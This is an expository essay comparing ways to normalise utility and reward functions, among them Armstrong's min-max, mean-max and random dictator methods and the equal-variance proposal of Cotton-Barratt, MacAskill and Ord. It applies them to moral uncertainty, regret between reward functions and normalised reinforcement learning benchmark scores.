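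Armstrong describes several ways to rescale utilities. Min-max normalisation divides by the value range, so the best policy's expected utility is 1 higher than the worst policy's. Economists call adding utilities on this scale "relative utilitarianism", which *Fair Utilitarianism* traces to Dhillon and Mertens (1999). Mean-max normalisation divides by the difference between the best policy's expected utility and the average policy's, so that this difference becomes 1.

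In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (July 2019), Armstrong interprets each unit as the amount of utility you would give up elsewhere to take control of a decision. The min-max unit is the amount you would give up to take control from a nemesis, an agent that would otherwise make your utility as low as possible. The mean-max unit is the amount you would give up to take control from a random process. In the three-action example these amounts are 10 and 4, and adding d raises them to 1,000 and 253. Variance doesn't have this interpretation, because it depends on the square of the utility.

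In 2018, Armstrong preferred mean-max because he saw an agent's job as moving the outcome from random to best. He doubted that the worst outcome should matter, and suspected that counting it would invite extortion. He didn't work through a case, but the three-action example can illustrate the concern. Suppose two utility functions have equal credence. The first gives a, b and c the values 10, 8 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 3 and 10. Both ranges are 10, and b has the highest normalised sum. Someone then makes a fourth option, d, possible, with a value of −990 under the first function and 0 under the second. Min-max now divides the first function by 1,000 and the second still by 10, so c has the highest sum. The threat of d has changed the choice from b, the compromise, to c, the best option under the second function, without being carried out.

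Mean-max doesn't prevent this. With d available, it divides the first function by 253 and the second by 6.75, and c wins again.

Armstrong later gave up the random policy as a baseline. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (September 2019), he points out that "random" may mean random outputs or random outcomes, so it is unclear whether A should count as more likely than B if more outputs lead to A. Adding an exact copy of an option also changes the average, and a random policy includes options that no utility function under consideration would recommend.

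His replacement is the random dictator policy, which picks a utility function at random, with probability equal to its credence, and follows that function's best policy. Each function's unit is the difference in value, under that function, between its best policy and the random dictator. In the example, the dictator chooses a or c with equal probability, which is worth 5 under either function, so both units are 5 and b wins. Adding d changes nothing, because neither function's best policy chooses it.

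Armstrong also noticed that this method can count credence twice. If the first function has 90% credence, the random dictator is worth 9 under the first function and 1 under the second, so the units are 1 and 9. Dividing by these units and weighting by credence gives the first function 81 times the weight of the second, although its credence is only nine times as high. He was unsure how serious this is, and the fixes he considered could make the result jump after a tiny change in the inputs.

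### The case for equal variance

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, argues for giving every theory the same variance. Their guiding principle is "equal say", the idea that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions.

They reject mean-max because it treats a theory and its mirror image differently, just as it gives R1 a unit of 4 and −R1 a unit of 6. They object to the range because it ignores everything between the extremes. A theory that divides almost all options into permitted and forbidden puts them at the two ends of its range, while a theory under which a few remote possibilities are extremely good or bad puts most options close together in the middle. Scaling both ranges to 1 gives the first theory far more influence over ordinary decisions.

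In an example from Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, Sophie can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Under range scaling, lying loses the whole range of the second theory. If a happy life counts as 1 and a life of agony as −1, saving a family of four gains 4 out of 20 billion under the first theory. Weighted by credence, the loss from lying is about 50 million times the gain. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord find this incredible, and note that Sophie still shouldn't lie if her credence in the absolute ban is only 0.000001%.

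Equal variance can reverse the result, depending on Sophie's other options. Suppose half of her possible options involve lying, so that lying is two standard deviations worse than telling the truth under the absolute ban. If the standard deviation under utilitarianism is ten lives, saving four lives gains 0.4 standard deviations. The weighted figures are 0.02 against lying and about 0.40 for it, so she should lie. If the standard deviation is a thousand lives, the weighted figure for lying is only 0.004, so she should tell the truth.

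Two formal arguments support using the standard deviation as the unit. The first treats a theory's values for the options as a point in space. A theory that values all options equally can't affect a decision, so a theory's distance from the nearest such point measures its influence. For the values (10, 8, 0), the nearest point by straight-line distance is (6, 6, 6). The distance is about 7.5, which is the standard deviation times √3. But if distance means the largest single difference, the nearest point is (5, 5, 5), and the distance is 5, half the range. The argument supports either unit, depending on which kind of distance is used. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer the straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they accept that it isn't obviously correct.

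The other argument uses voting power, the chance that a vote decides an election. Suppose we know nothing about how someone divides their credence, and we add a tiny amount to one theory. This can reverse the order of two options only if they were nearly tied, and the chance of a reversal is proportional to the difference between the options under that theory. Equalising this chance gives every theory the same average absolute difference between options. But a reversal also gains more under the theory when the difference is larger. The chance multiplied by the gain is therefore proportional to the squared difference, and equalising the average squared difference is the same as equalising the variance.

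### Objections to equal variance

One objection is that the variance depends on how we count options. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord, describes two theories that assign the values (18, 16, 6, 0) and (10, 4, 4, 22) to four options. Both have a variance of 54. If the last option turns out to be two options with no morally relevant difference, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, while the ranges stay the same. The book solves this by giving each option a weight and dividing that weight when the option splits, but someone has to choose the weights.

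Armstrong raises a problem that these weights don't obviously solve. Suppose the agent in the three-action example first sees whether a distant star looks red or blue, with equal probability, and can choose a different action for each colour. The colour affects nothing of value, but there are now nine deterministic policies instead of three. The range of values is still 10 and the best value is still 4 above the average, but the standard deviation drops from 4.3 to 3.1, because a good action for one colour is often averaged with a bad action for the other. The regret of b therefore rises from 0.46 to 0.65 standard deviations. In reinforcement learning, a designer could cause the same change by adding an irrelevant sensor.

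The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects to giving theories equal say, because one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord agree when the aim is to find out how much is really at stake under each theory. For example, suppose that only humans have value under one theory, while under another each animal also has half the value of a human. In a world of 100 humans and 800 animals, the total value is 100 under the first theory and 500 under the second. Scaling both ranges to 100 cuts the value of the humans under the second theory from 100 to 20, although humans originally had the same value under both. Equal variance would distort this comparison too, so MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend it only for theories whose stakes have no true common measure.

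Supporters of equal variance disagree about which options to include when calculating the variance. A narrow method rescales the theories separately for each decision, and a broad one rescales them once over all the decisions a person might face. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer the broad version because narrow methods can produce cycles. Suppose three theories have credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and rank three options C > B > A, A > C > B and B > A > C, respectively. When only two options are available, any narrow method adds up the credence on each side, so B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively choose the narrow version anyway, partly because nobody can survey all conceivable options.

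### Adding needs equal stakes, comparing does not

Adding rescaled utilities sets an exchange rate between the original functions. If we divide one function by 10 and another by 1,000, a gain of 10 under the first offsets a loss of 1,000 under the second. Sophie's case is an objection to the rate that the range sets, under which one lie offsets an enormous number of lives.

A distance between reward functions involves no such exchange. It measures how differently two functions rank policies, so its unit must scale with the reward but need not make the stakes equal. R1 and −R1 rank policies in opposite orders whether their rewards are in pounds or lives. Similarly, we don't need to decide how many lives a lie is worth to say that following utilitarianism may lose the whole range under the absolute ban on lying.

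The random dictator shows how far apart the two tasks are. With two equally likely reward functions, the dictator follows π1 half the time and π2 half the time, so the unit for R1 is

J1(π1) − ½[J1(π1) + J1(π2)] = ½[J1(π1) − J1(π2)]

This unit is half the regret from following π2. Dividing the regret by it always gives 2, however large the loss is, so the unit is useless for measuring regret even though it handles the threat well when we add utilities.

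Some of the criticisms carry over. An extreme option makes ordinary losses look small, and regret measured in standard deviations depends on irrelevant sensors. The narrow/broad distinction also matters, because the value range is specific to one environment and may change when an option is added or removed.

The question of stakes comes up again when we average normalised regrets over several tasks or train an agent on the sum of several learned rewards, because both involve adding. A reader of Armstrong's 2018 post suggested making a dollar worth the same under every theory. This uses outside information about stakes, as pounds did for the company with two tasks, but it fails for a theory under which money has no value.

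### Benchmark scores between random and expert

Reinforcement learning benchmarks usually measure from a random policy. On Atari video games, researchers often report a human-normalised score, and benchmarks for simulated robots commonly use a trained expert instead of a human. The formula is

score = [J(π) − J(random)] / [J(reference) − J(random)]

often multiplied by 100. If the reference is the best policy, 1 minus the score is the regret divided by best minus random.

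A random policy is an easy baseline to obtain because, unlike the worst policy, it needs no training, and averaging enough runs gives its value to any desired precision. The best policy isn't needed either, since a human player or an existing agent can serve as the reference.

However, the scores have no fixed limits. In the three-action example, with the best policy as the reference, "always b" scores 0.5 and "always c" scores −1.5. If the reference is instead a human who always takes b, "always a" scores 2. In practice, one of the Halfcheetah agents that Li and colleagues trained on the negated reward had a negative score.

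A disastrous action that is easy to avoid can make nearly every agent look good. With d available and the best policy as the reference, the random policy is worth −243, so "always b" scores 0.99 and "always c" scores 0.96. An agent that earns nothing looks almost perfect because it avoids d, which a random policy takes a quarter of the time.

The score also depends on what "random" means. If a controller has two buttons for c, a policy that presses buttons at random is worth 4.5 instead of 6, and the score of "always b" rises from 0.5 to 0.64. Choosing a fixed policy at random can also give a different average value from choosing a random action at every step. Suppose staying in a game earns 1 a step, and leaving earns 0 and ends the game. With γ = 0.9, always staying is worth 10 and always leaving is worth 0, so the average fixed policy is worth 5. An agent that chooses at random on each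 step is worth only about 0.9, because it soon leaves.

A benchmark score describes one trained policy, so it provides no worst-case guarantee like STARC's. We can convert a STARC bound into the benchmark's unit by multiplying it by the value range and dividing by the difference between the reference and random policies' values. If the reference is the best policy, this multiplies the bound by 2.5 in the three-action example and by about 250 when only one policy in a million causes the disaster. In the second case, a policy whose regret is guaranteed to be at most 1% of the value range could still lose 2.5 times the gap between the best policy and a random one.
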